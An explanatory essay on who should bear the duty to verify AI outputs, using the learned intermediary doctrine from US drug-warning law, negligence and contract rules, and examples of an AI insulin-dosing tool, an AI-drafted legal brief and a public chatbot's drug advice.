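# Who Should Have to Verify AI Outputs: Learned Intermediaries, Nondelegable Duties and the EU AI Act

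## The duty to verify an AI output and the four parties who could carry it

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether it is correct before anyone acts on it. The output may be a diagnosis, a drug dose, a citation in a court filing or advice to a member of the public. Four parties could verify it. The developer builds the system and puts it on the market. The deploying firm, such as a hospital or a law firm, uses the system in its work. The professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the output to serve a patient or client. The end user is a member of the public who gets the output without a professional in between.

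Courts, legislators and contracting companies all influence which of the four parties must verify an AI output. Their choice determines who pays when a mistake hurts somebody, and it also affects whether anyone catches the mistake beforehand. A rule can settle who pays and still do little to get mistakes caught before they cause harm.

### Why outputs need checking

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and drafting tools, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its sentences are equally fluent and assured whether or not they are true, and the false ones are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to how developers train and grade their models. Most tests penalise a model for admitting that it is unsure, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

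Models have improved in this respect. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has found 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin credits mostly better models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that his count covers only filers who were caught, and only where a court wrote about it.

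### Three cases

The first case is a hospital tool that suggests insulin doses. It reads the patient's weight, recent blood sugar and earlier doses from the record, then suggests a dose, such as 20 units for the evening, which the doctor can accept or change. This evening the patient has stopped eating, so 20 units could push their blood sugar dangerously low. The nurse knows the patient isn't eating, but nobody has entered it in the record. The patient is invented, but such tools exist. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that Zhongshan Hospital in China has had one since December 2022 that shows an explanation with each dose.

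In the second, a lawyer has an AI tool draft a brief opposing a motion to dismiss a client's lawsuit. The draft cites thirty cases, including one that does not exist and another that does not support the point it is cited for. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts such mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A free online lookup quickly exposes the invented case, but catching the misused one requires a careful reading of the decision. Checking whether a later court has overturned a case requires a citator, a database (usually a paid one) that tracks whether decisions still stand. If the draft concedes a point unnecessarily, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice.

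The third case involves no professional. A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder hurts her back and asks a public chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies that ordinary doses are fine. But ibuprofen can raise the lithium in her blood to a toxic level. A good current model may well get this question right, but chatbots have failed on harder questions about medicines. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. The models gave confident answers that varied from one attempt to the next, often disagreed with the published evidence and came with invented citations.

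### Checking one output and testing the system

The lawyer who looks up each of the thirty citations is doing an output check, which means examining one particular output before anyone acts on it. A system test measures how often a system makes errors across many cases, before or during its use. Neither can replace the other. A developer may know that its insulin tool is right 199 times in 200, but the doctor can't use that figure to determine whether tonight's 20 units is the exception. She also can't work out the error rate from what she sees on the ward. If she sees ten suggestions a week, she will meet one error every twenty weeks on average, which is far too few for her to notice if an update doubles the rate.

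*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a system test by the outside company Artificial Analysis, puts factual questions from fields including health and law to many models and lets them decline to answer. In the results from autumn 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. The company calls this share the hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%. The company had removed questions that models no longer found difficult, so 22% should not be read as the error rate in everyday use. A lawyer who can look things up may prefer the more accurate model, but the woman with the lithium is probably better off with one that usually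 declines when it does not have the right answer.

Most outsiders have to trust a developer's test figures. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day, while the figure for the previous model had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of performance. That may be true, but a hospital reading the page that afternoon could not have known which figure to believe. A test can also measure the wrong thing. The review *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* found that most studies of AI dosing tools measured how accurately the tool predicted a dose, and few measured whether patients did better.

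An output check can turn into a system test. In 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the plan as real-time review by a doctor for the first 250 patients, then review after the fact for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, describes it as review of 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. In both accounts the early reviews are output checks, which can stop a bad renewal. Once the doctor looks only afterwards, the review does little for the patient who already has the tablets and becomes a system test that benefits later patients.

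If the doctors find no mistakes in 250 reviews, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). This assumes that the doctors would have recognised every mistake.

### What each party sees, spends and can pay

The developer knows how it trained the system and, if customers report back, how the system fails across all of them, but it does not know that a particular patient has skipped dinner. It is well placed to run system tests, because it can run a large test and spread the cost over every customer. To check outputs, it would have to put its own staff on every ward. A big developer can usually pay for harm or insure against it, but a start-up may have little money to do either.

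A hospital can measure how the insulin tool performs on its own patients. It also controls which parts of the record feed the tool, how many patients each doctor has, and whether the screen makes it easy to change a dose, none of which the developer or the doctor controls. A small clinic has the same responsibilities but nobody on staff who could run a test. Hospitals generally carry insurance, and they are already liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work (vicarious liability).

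Only the professional can readily compare the output with facts that were never entered into the computer. She has to spend time checking each output. At five minutes a citation, the thirty citations in the brief take two and a half hours, which offsets some of the time the tool saved. A heavy workload can also make checking uneven. In China, official standards require somebody to review every prescription before the pharmacy dispenses it, and *Performance of large language models in prescription review* attributes uneven reviewing to a daily workload of hundreds to thousands of prescriptions. A pharmacist who reviews a thousand in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Professionals can usually pay for harm up to the limit of their malpractice insurance.

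That leaves the end user, who knows her own symptoms and what is in her medicine cabinet. Asking a pharmacist might take her only ten minutes, but she needs a reason to doubt the answer first. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models handle concepts that do not exist, points out that models invent most about rare and specialised subjects, which are also the ones people ask them about because they lack expertise. The end user also cannot usefully compensate anyone for the harm, since she is the one who suffers it. Court filings give some idea of what happens when laypeople have to check for themselves. UNC Law Library notes that in about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database by June 2026, the person who filed the false material had no lawyer.

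The AI system itself cannot carry the duty. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own promise of a discount. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) objects on practical grounds that an AI system has "no pockets from which to pay". She would treat it as a subordinate and hold liable whoever has most power to supervise and direct it. She argues that this is usually the developer early in a system's life, and increasingly the firm using it as use spreads. Where several parties share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable, meaning that the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and they then divide it among themselves. Her proposal concerns who should pay, however, and the party best placed to supervise a system in general may be badly placed to check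 a particular output, such as a patient's drug dose.

### How a duty to check becomes liability

Most claims over a missed error would be in negligence, which means carelessness that injures someone. The injured person has to prove four things. In the insulin example, the doctor owed the patient reasonable care (duty). She accepted the 20 units without asking whether he had eaten, a question a reasonably careful doctor would have asked (breach). Had she asked, he would not have had the drug at that dose (causation). Finally, he suffered harm. Causation also requires foreseeability, which means that a sensible person would have seen that kind of harm coming. Lior observes that much depends on how broadly a court frames this. Almost anyone could predict that an AI system will sometimes go wrong, but hardly anyone could predict how. She favours the broad framing because nearly everyone would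 escape liability under the narrow one.

Under strict liability, a seller is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every possible care, though the injured person must still prove the defect and the causal link. A failure-to-warn claim is narrower and alleges that the maker gave inadequate instructions or did not disclose a known danger. If the insulin tool doesn't account for missed meals and the developer never told the hospital, the patient might sue for failure to warn. For prescription drugs, American courts generally accept a warning to the prescribing doctor in place of one to the patient, a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine.

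Judges create some duties to check case by case, as with the doctor's duty of reasonable care. Others come from statutes, regulations or court rules. The EU AI Act is the broadest example (it calls the developer a "provider" and the deploying firm a "deployer"), but a rule can also be a single sentence. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its court rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. That requirement plainly covers the invented case in the AI-drafted brief. It is less clear whether it covers a real case that a later court has overturned, and it does not cover the needless concession.

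The third source is contract. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to send the state regular reports, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the company has supplied analyses of cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. Contracts between private firms often make the customer do the checking instead. A developer may sell the insulin tool on condition that the hospital's doctors review every dose and that the hospital covers any claims. Such a term can shift the cost of a claim from one signatory to the other, but the patient signed nothing and ordinarily keeps his claim. Some duties are nondelegable, meaning that their holder remains liable even after giving the task to someone else.

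### What counts as real checking

A person with a duty to check an AI output may fail to check it, or may check it and miss the error. The check works only if the person looks at the output, can detect the error, and acts on it.

All three can fail, even when no AI is involved. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation about giving opioids, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the required double-check, and only 55% spotted an allergy in the patient's record. Ability is a separate problem from diligence. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists on 91 scenarios containing prescribing errors, and the best arrangement, a pharmacist working with an AI assistant, reached 61% accuracy. The evidence here on acting is plausible opinion rather than measurement. A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare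 Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor given a confident wrong answer "may not feel able to question it".

Science publishing shows the combined effect on a large scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations in papers sent to arXiv, where researchers post work before journal review, get past the moderators. This may be unsurprising, since nobody asked the moderators to audit reference lists. Journals are a better test because they have editors and expert reviewers. When the researchers followed 2,241 biology papers with untraceable references from first posting to journal publication, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions.

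In an example with invented numbers, the insulin tool produces 100 wrong doses in a year, and hospital policy makes a doctor responsible for checking every dose. The doctors properly check 60 of the wrong doses and recognise the error in 30, so their detection rate (the share of wrong outputs they catch) is 30%. They change 27 of those doses and defer to the tool on the other three. As a result, 73 wrong doses reach patients even though a doctor was responsible for checking each one.

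Negligence law may not compensate those 73 people either. A doctor who checked and missed the error did not breach her duty if a reasonably careful colleague would have missed it too. If she never checked, her lawyer can argue that checking would have made no difference.

The three shares multiply (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27), so perfecting only one of them still lets many errors through. If the hospital gets its doctors to look at all 100 errors, 55 still get through. If it leaves their habits alone but gives them what they need to recognise every error they look at, 46 get through. If the developer instead halves the number of errors at the source, about 37 get through without any change on the ward, provided that the doctors keep checking as they did before. They may check less, however, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence against it, which psychologists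 call automation bias, and a tool that is rarely wrong gives them less reason to resist it.

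## How drug law lets a warning to the doctor stand for a warning to the patient

A company that sells hair dye has to warn the people who use it, but under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that sells a prescription drug can generally warn the doctor instead, who then decides what the patient needs to hear. American courts have allowed this since the middle of the twentieth century.

Both rules would apply to the woman who takes lithium. Lithium's manufacturers warn doctors about ibuprofen and similar painkillers. If her doctor never passed the warning on, she may have a claim against the doctor, but not against the lithium company. She can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so its manufacturer has to warn her directly.

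Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey by a law firm that defends drug companies, finds precedent for the doctrine in all fifty states. Another of the firm's posts, *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, counts 37 states where the highest court or the legislature has adopted it. In the other thirteen, it rests on weaker authority.

### Where the doctrine came from

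FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* traces the idea to *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*, a 1948 New York trial court decision. The drug was available only on prescription, and the court saw no reason to think a doctor would rely on the manufacturer's knowledge of drugs and doses instead of his own. Later courts added practical reasons. Two that Reed Smith (1998) mentions are that a frightened patient might refuse a drug that would save his life and that the manufacturer has no sure way to reach him.

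The name came from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeal that the drug company lost in the Eighth Circuit. Cornish took Aralen, a brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. The first medical article on this side effect appeared in October 1959, almost a year after she started. Sterling revised its "product card" for the drug in 1960, and its salesmen gave the new card to doctors, but according to testimony, doctors did not regularly look at these cards. Sterling did not write to every doctor about the danger until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

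Sterling argued that it owed no warning to the few people who were unusually sensitive. Makers of cosmetics had won cases on that ground, because a label cannot help a customer who doesn't know she has an allergy. The court replied that a prescription drug is different because the patient's doctor is "a learned intermediary". A doctor who knows the early symptoms can watch for them and stop the drug in time. So the phrase was first used as a reason to hold a company liable, although companies now mostly use it as a defence.

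Judge Wisdom gave the fullest statement of the rationale in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). He reasoned that prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently, and that the doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient, can weigh the benefit against the danger for that person. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), a law firm's note on whether the doctrine could extend to medical AI, divides this rationale into three premises: doctors have the expertise to evaluate a drug, they deal directly with the patient, and they are best placed to give personal advice, including warnings.

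The standard modern wording is in section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its restatements but are not bound by them. Under section 6(d), a drug is defective if the company fails to give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the company knows or has reason to know that providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient. Much of the later argument is about whether providers are in that position, which a doctor's licence alone does not establish.

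### Working through a claim

A patient who sues over a missing warning must first show that the warning to the doctor was inadequate. Justice Groban (2024) set out California's test in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. A company must tell doctors about any risk that the medical community does not generally know, unless the risk is speculative or negligible. In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a reasonably prudent company would have known of the risk and warned about it. In strict liability, the patient need only prove that the company failed to warn adequately of a risk that was known, or could have been known, from the best science of the time.

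How the company delivers the warning also matters, as Sterling's product cards showed, and so does what else it tells doctors. In an earlier California case, *Love v. Wolf*, the court raised the possibility that aggressive promotion to doctors could cancel out a warning printed on the package insert.

In California, a company has no duty to warn doctors of a danger the whole profession already knows. If only this particular doctor knew, the company may still have breached its duty, but the patient will struggle to show that the breach made any difference. Groban cites a federal case, *Odom v. G.D. Searle*, that failed because the doctor had learned of the risk independently, so a stronger warning would not have changed what he did.

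The last step is causation, where *Himes* changed the argument in California. Michelle Himes had severe depression that had not responded to at least nine drugs. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times with a device made by Somatics. She said that she had been told only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks. A federal trial judge threw out her claim because a better warning would not have changed the doctor's decision. The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether only the doctor's decision counted.

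The California court held that a patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have passed the stronger warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The court reasoned from the law of informed consent, under which doctors explain the risks and patients decide. If only the doctor's choice mattered, it would be hard to see why doctors have to explain the risks.

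The test is still demanding, because the imagined patient hears the warning from a doctor who continues to recommend the treatment, perhaps as a last resort. The court conceded that it may be rare for a prudent person to refuse in those circumstances. It also would not rely on Himes's own account of what she would have done, because hindsight colours such testimony. Boranian, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, complains that plaintiffs are already stretching the ruling, and stresses that the company's duty is still to warn the doctor.

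*Using Learned Intermediary* (Rybicki and Sacks, 2025) describes the doctrine as an exception to the general duty to warn consumers. Himes argued that if the doctrine is an exception for companies that warn doctors, a company that fails to warn them loses the exception and should have warned her directly. She would then not have had to prove what her doctor would have done if warned. The court rejected this argument because, in California, the doctrine defines whom the company must warn. A company that fails to warn the doctor breaches that duty but does not acquire a separate duty to warn the patient.

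Somatics's lawyer said at the hearing that Himes's doctor had never read anything the company sent him. If so, he might not have read a better warning either. The court left open the difficult question of whether that would defeat Himes's claim, because nobody had asked it to decide. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a federal appeals court applying California law had ruled for the company because the prescribing doctor had not read its warning. The logic is sound, but it has the uncomfortable result that a company with a poor warning does better if the doctor is careless than if he is diligent.

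Some courts presume that people would have heeded a proper warning unless the company produces evidence otherwise. Judge Wisdom did this in *Reyes*, under Texas law, because a mother's testimony about what she would have done would be "both speculative and self-serving". The presumption decides many cases in which nobody can know what the person would have done.

### Claims that the doctrine leaves alone

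The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't protect a company from liability for manufacturing defects. If a batch of tablets contains twice the intended dose, the company is liable however careful it was and whatever it told the doctor. The doctor could not have detected the fault by reading about the drug. The patient can also sue the doctor for prescribing carelessly or for not telling her about a material risk.

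Design claims are more complicated, because the plaintiff argues that the company should not have sold the drug in that form at all. Under section 6(c) of the American Law Institute's restatement, a drug's design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew the drug's risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Hardly any drug fails that test, because a drug that harms most people still passes if it helps a small group. The law relies on good warnings to doctors to protect everyone else.

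Comment k of the previous restatement exempts "unavoidably unsafe" products from strict liability if the company makes them properly and gives proper warnings. Its standard example is the old rabies vaccine, which could cause terrible harm but was less dangerous than rabies. Henderson and Twerski (2023), in *Drug Design Liability*, describe how comment k helped for a time to block design claims against drug makers, until plaintiffs' lawyers began to weaken the rule. Some states now make the company prove that the drug's benefits justified its risks and that nobody could have made it safer at the time. The protection a warning gives against a design claim therefore varies by state.

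### When the company has to warn the patient

**Mass immunisation.** In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had polio symptoms, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Six months earlier the US Surgeon General had reported that the vaccine seemed to cause fewer than one case of polio per million doses, mostly among adults. An extract from the report came with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist didn't read it, and the posters urging people to attend mentioned no risk.

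In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Judge Merrill held that Wyeth should have made sure the warning reached Davis. The vaccine was legally a prescription drug, but nobody had dispensed it as one. The reason for warning only doctors was that a doctor would weigh the risk for each patient, and no doctor had done so. Wyeth knew this because its salesman had helped to organise the vaccination clinics, and it could have used posters, forms or a spoken warning.

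Wyeth answered that anyone would have accepted odds of one in a million. Merrill pointed out that an American over twenty had only about a 0.9 in a million chance of catching paralytic polio naturally that year. Davis faced roughly equal risks either way, so he had a real choice. One judge dissented because Wyeth had told the local medical society about the danger and the society had decided to go ahead.

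*Reyes* took this further. Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse gave her the vaccine at a county clinic in Texas, and about two weeks later she developed polio. The nurse had read the package insert, but she testified that it was not the clinic nurses' practice to pass its warnings on to parents. Wyeth argued that this time it had taken no part in running the clinic, but one of its own expert witnesses said the industry knew that most people got the vaccine at clinics or in mass campaigns. Wisdom found this sufficient and upheld a $200,000 verdict. A company cannot rely on professionals to use its product as they are supposed to if it has reason to know that they don't.

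**Contraceptives.** In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Carole MacDonald had a stroke after about three years on the pill. The company's booklet for patients warned of blood clots but did not use the word "stroke", and she said she would not have taken the pill if it had. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the company had to warn women directly. Its reasons were specific to the pill. Healthy women choose it for themselves, the doctor often plays a fairly passive part, and they may then see the doctor only once a year. Federal rules already required a leaflet for patients, so a direct warning was feasible. These reasons apply poorly to an antibiotic for a patient in intensive care, and few states have followed Massachusetts even for the pill.

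In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients must warn them as well as their doctors. Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implanted under the skin of the arm, to women on television and in magazines. Women later complained of side effects and of painful, scarring removals that the advertisements had not mentioned. Because Wyeth was already advertising to patients, it could not easily claim that it had no way to reach them. Hall's *Reimagining the Learned Intermediary Rule for the New Pharmaceutical Marketplace* quotes the court's complaint that the law relied on "images of health care that no longer exist". The court limited the exception by presuming that a company had met its duty if it had complied with federal rules on advertising and labelling, although a patient could try to rebut that presumption.

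### West Virginia, Texas and Canada

West Virginia went furthest when its highest court refused in 2007 to adopt the learned intermediary doctrine at all. According to the opinion on the website of the West Virginia Judiciary (2023), the case concerned a Mrs Gellner, who died suddenly on her third day of taking Propulsid. Her doctor had prescribed it and given her free samples from the representatives of its maker, Janssen. The court reasoned that companies that can advertise to patients can also warn them. A separate opinion in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* added that if only a doctor will read the warning, the company has no reason to keep it short and clear, and the instructions "can drone on for pages". In 2016 the state legislature overturned the result. A drug company there is now liable for a failure to warn only if it unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers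 who could have reduced the risk, and that failure caused the injury.

The Texas Supreme Court had ruled the other way in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). Patricia Hamilton was receiving infusions of Remicade for Crohn's disease when she saw a company video about the drug that did not mention a lupus-like illness she later developed. The Supreme Court removed an exception that a lower court had created for advertising to patients. Hamilton had seen the video only after her doctor prescribed the drug, so the video had not led her to it. As Groban recounts, the court also found no evidence that Hamilton or her doctors would have acted differently with a better warning.

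These two cases conflict less over the facts than their outcomes suggest. The Texas court expressly left open what it would do about a company that deliberately misled patients, and Hamilton's video was a weak test of whether advertising weakens the doctor's role. The Norplant advertisements, which encouraged women to ask for the product, were a better test. The reasoning in *Karl* is harder to defend. Mrs Gellner's doctor chose the drug for her, and a general argument about television advertising does not show that he failed to exercise judgment. The objection to long and unreadable warnings is stronger, because it would hold even if no company advertised.

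Canada kept the doctrine but made causation easier to prove. Susan Hollis had silicone breast implants in 1983, and one of them ruptured. Dow Corning had told surgeons about ruptures during surgery but had not adequately warned them about ruptures from ordinary activity afterwards. It argued that her surgeon would not have passed on a fuller warning anyway. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held that she did not have to disprove this. Otherwise a patient could lose her claim against the surgeon because nobody had warned him, and her claim against the company because he might not have passed the warning on. The court also asked what Hollis herself would have done if properly warned, whereas California courts ask what a prudent person in her place would have done.

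### Whether doctors filter warnings and pass them on

The doctrine depends on doctors using a warning when they choose a treatment and telling the patient what she needs to know. Researchers have measured both, though never in a way that exactly matches the legal question.

*Physician Communication When Prescribing New Medications* (Tarn et al., 2006) is the best-known study of what doctors tell patients about new medicines. It analysed recordings of 185 visits to 45 family doctors, internists and cardiologists in Sacramento in 1999, during which the doctors prescribed 243 new medicines. The doctors explained the purpose of 87% of the medicines and named 74%, but they mentioned side effects for only 35% and said how long to take the medicine for 34%.

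So for roughly 158 of the 243 medicines, the patient heard nothing from the doctor about side effects. Some of these omissions may not have mattered, since some of the drugs were presumably low-risk and the patient may have learned about side effects from a pharmacist or leaflet. But the doctors knew they were being recorded, which if anything should have made them more thorough. The figures are old, but they do not support a general presumption that a warning given to a doctor reaches the patient. They also make the *Himes* route to compensation look narrow, because a patient who has to prove that her doctor would have told her about a risk may have a doctor who seldom mentions side effects, a difficulty that *Hollis* removes.

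Training can change this habit. In a later controlled trial (2013), Tarn and colleagues gave some doctors an hour's training in discussing new medicines, along with a handout for patients. They scored each conversation out of five for whether it covered the medicine's name, purpose, directions, duration and side effects. Across 113 new prescriptions, the trained doctors averaged 3.95 and the others 2.86. The trial was small and measured only conversations, so it does not show whether fewer patients came to harm.

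The closest evidence on the other half of the doctor's role comes from prescribing software, which interrupts a doctor with an alert about problems such as an interaction between two drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early studies and found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. These rates alone are weak evidence about safety, because if most alerts are irrelevant to the patient, overriding them is the filtering that the doctrine expects of a doctor.

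In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined whether prescribers were justified in overriding alerts. Over three years, prescribers received 157,483 alerts and overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. For allergy alerts, 92% of the overrides were appropriate, often because the record listed an allergy the patient did not have. For alerts that called for a dose adjustment because the patient had poor kidney function, only 12% were.

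Inappropriate overrides are also associated with harm. Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of that gap may reflect sicker patients or reviewers who judged a decision more harshly when it looked dangerous, but it is too large to dismiss. An alert is also easier to heed than a manufacturer's warning, because it appears on the screen at the moment of prescribing, while a package insert helps only if the doctor has read it and remembers it.

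To address such problems, Hall would have courts ask in each case whether an effective intermediary stood between the company and the patient. He argues that doctors now have less time and less control over which drugs they prescribe, although he acknowledges a study that found office visits had not become shorter. But a company writes one warning for millions of patients and cannot know which of their doctors will be rushed, so under his proposal it would probably have to warn every patient directly to be safe. That objection was serious when companies had no way to reach patients, but it is weaker for drugs that already come with a leaflet.

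## Deciding whether a professional can take over an AI developer's duty

AI developers that sell to hospitals and law firms would like to be able to warn the professional and leave the rest to her, as drug companies can. Courts have hardly begun to decide whether to allow this. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds that no clear framework has emerged from claims against AI developers. It adds that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product. The learned intermediary doctrine is a rule about product warnings, so it may not cover such software. Even where the doctrine doesn't apply, the reasons behind it help show when a professional can fairly take over a developer's duty.

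### A test with five conditions

A drug company can rely on health-care providers only if they are in a position to reduce the risk. A professional who uses an AI tool is in that position if five things are true:

1. She knows enough, apart from the tool, to recognise a wrong output.
2. She has information about how this system tends to fail.
3. She can see what this particular output rests on.
4. She has time to check it.
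5. She has the power to refuse it.

Drug law already relies on most of this: an expert who can choose another treatment, a package insert that describes the risks, and somebody who weighs them for each patient. AI adds the need for the professional to see what an output is based on, because a dose tool, unlike a drug, influences the doctor's judgment, on which the learned intermediary doctrine relies.

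No single party can supply all five things a professional needs to take over the duty. The professional brings her own knowledge, the developer has to provide the information about failures and the basis of each output, and the hospital or law firm largely controls her time and her freedom to refuse. So a developer could do everything right and still have no effective intermediary. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, describes the learned intermediary doctrine as a useful analogy, but a strained one when a clinician cannot realistically verify the system or when proper oversight depends on arrangements outside her control.

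If the doctor can't take over the duty, a drug company would have to warn the patient directly. Such a warning is little use for the insulin tool, because a patient in a hospital bed can do almost nothing if told that tonight's dose may be wrong. The developer therefore has to make the tool safer, stop selling it for that use or pay for the harm.

In *Reyes*, the polio vaccine case, general industry knowledge was enough to show that Wyeth could not rely on the clinics. An AI developer may have far better evidence in its own logs. If doctors typically accept a suggested dose within three seconds, the developer has reason to know that few of them are checking. A high acceptance rate alone proves little, since nearly every dose may be right.

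### Why a drug label is a poor model for an AI warning

A drug label describes the known risks of a fixed product. Every tablet in a good batch is the same, and what doctors learned about the drug last year still holds. An AI model can err differently on each output, and its developer can change it overnight. Doctors might learn that the insulin tool suggests too much for patients with weak kidneys and get used to reducing its doses. If an update then fixes the problem and nobody tells them, they will give those patients too little insulin.

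A doctor can't tell from a drug label which patient will suffer a side effect either. But the doctor can often watch for early symptoms and stop the drug, whereas a wrong dose suggestion may look like a correct one until the patient's blood sugar falls.

Hogan Lovells notes that developers also struggle to decide what to put in a warning, because they have to disclose uncertainty without overstating the danger or making the tool useless. A general warning such as "This system may make mistakes" applies to every output, so it doesn't help a doctor check any particular one. A warning that the system has no information on whether the patient has eaten is more useful, because the doctor can then ask.

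### Applying the test to the insulin tool and the brief

Knowing how to dose insulin may not be enough for a doctor to take over the developer's duty if the AI tool is better at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool gets 995 of 1,000 doses right. A doctor who reworks each dose from the same record catches three of the five errors but also mistakenly objects to 2% of the correct doses, or about 20. Only three of her roughly 23 objections are right. After a few months, she could reasonably conclude that the tool is more reliable than she is. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a 2021 article, calls the idea that AI systems only ever advise a "legal fiction". It argues that clinicians are unlikely to catch most AI errors in daily practice, especially if they have been told that the system outperforms them.

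The missed meal is different because the nurse knows about it and the tool lacks that information. The doctor can ask the nurse and correct the dose without being better than the tool at calculating insulin. It's reasonable to leave the doctor to catch this error if the developer has warned the hospital that the tool doesn't account for meals, the screen lists the facts behind the 20 units, and the doctor has time to ask and is free to change the dose.

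Suppose an update makes the tool suggest 22 units instead of 20 for patients with weak kidneys. It would not be reasonable to leave the professional to catch this error, because she has no information that the tool lacks and 22 looks as plausible as 20. Only a system test would reveal the problem. A sensible test for transferring the duty therefore applies to each kind of error separately, and a single tool can pass for one kind and fail for another.

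The lawyer with the AI-drafted brief does better on nearly every criterion. Lawyers now know that AI tools invent cases, and she can check every citation without knowing how the model works. The developer could not have recognised the needless concession. The lawyer's main weakness is lack of time. A junior lawyer whose firm allows her half an hour for thirty citations has one minute for each, which is enough to confirm that a case exists but not to read it.

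### The dispute over protecting developers

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that advises patients directly, where they think the basis for shielding the developer disappears, from AI that advises a clinician. In the second case, a tool in the medical record might flag a drug interaction or suggest a dose, and the doctor decides what reaches the patient. They conclude that the learned intermediary doctrine "may still shield" the developer from failure-to-warn claims here. In making this cautious prediction about courts, they assume that the doctor exercises independent judgment, which is the point in doubt. Winston & Strawn go further and suggest that AI could strengthen the doctrine, because a doctor with a good assistant is more learned than a doctor without one. Their argument is strongest when the doctor and the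 system reach the same recommendation separately, since their agreement adds nothing if the doctor has merely adopted the system's answer.

Etkin and Joralemon also report other scholars' argument that, as the tools improve, a doctor who fails to consult one could be committing malpractice. That would weaken her power to refuse, because she would have to justify every departure from the tool, while the developer would still cite her independence.

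Critics object that the learned intermediary doctrine would shield developers from liability for errors that no professional can see. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) calls the doctrine a "categorical mismatch" with generative AI. The doctrine presumes that the doctor is well placed to evaluate the product, but when a model invents fluent evidence for its answer, the doctor is less able than the developer to detect the failure under ordinary working conditions.

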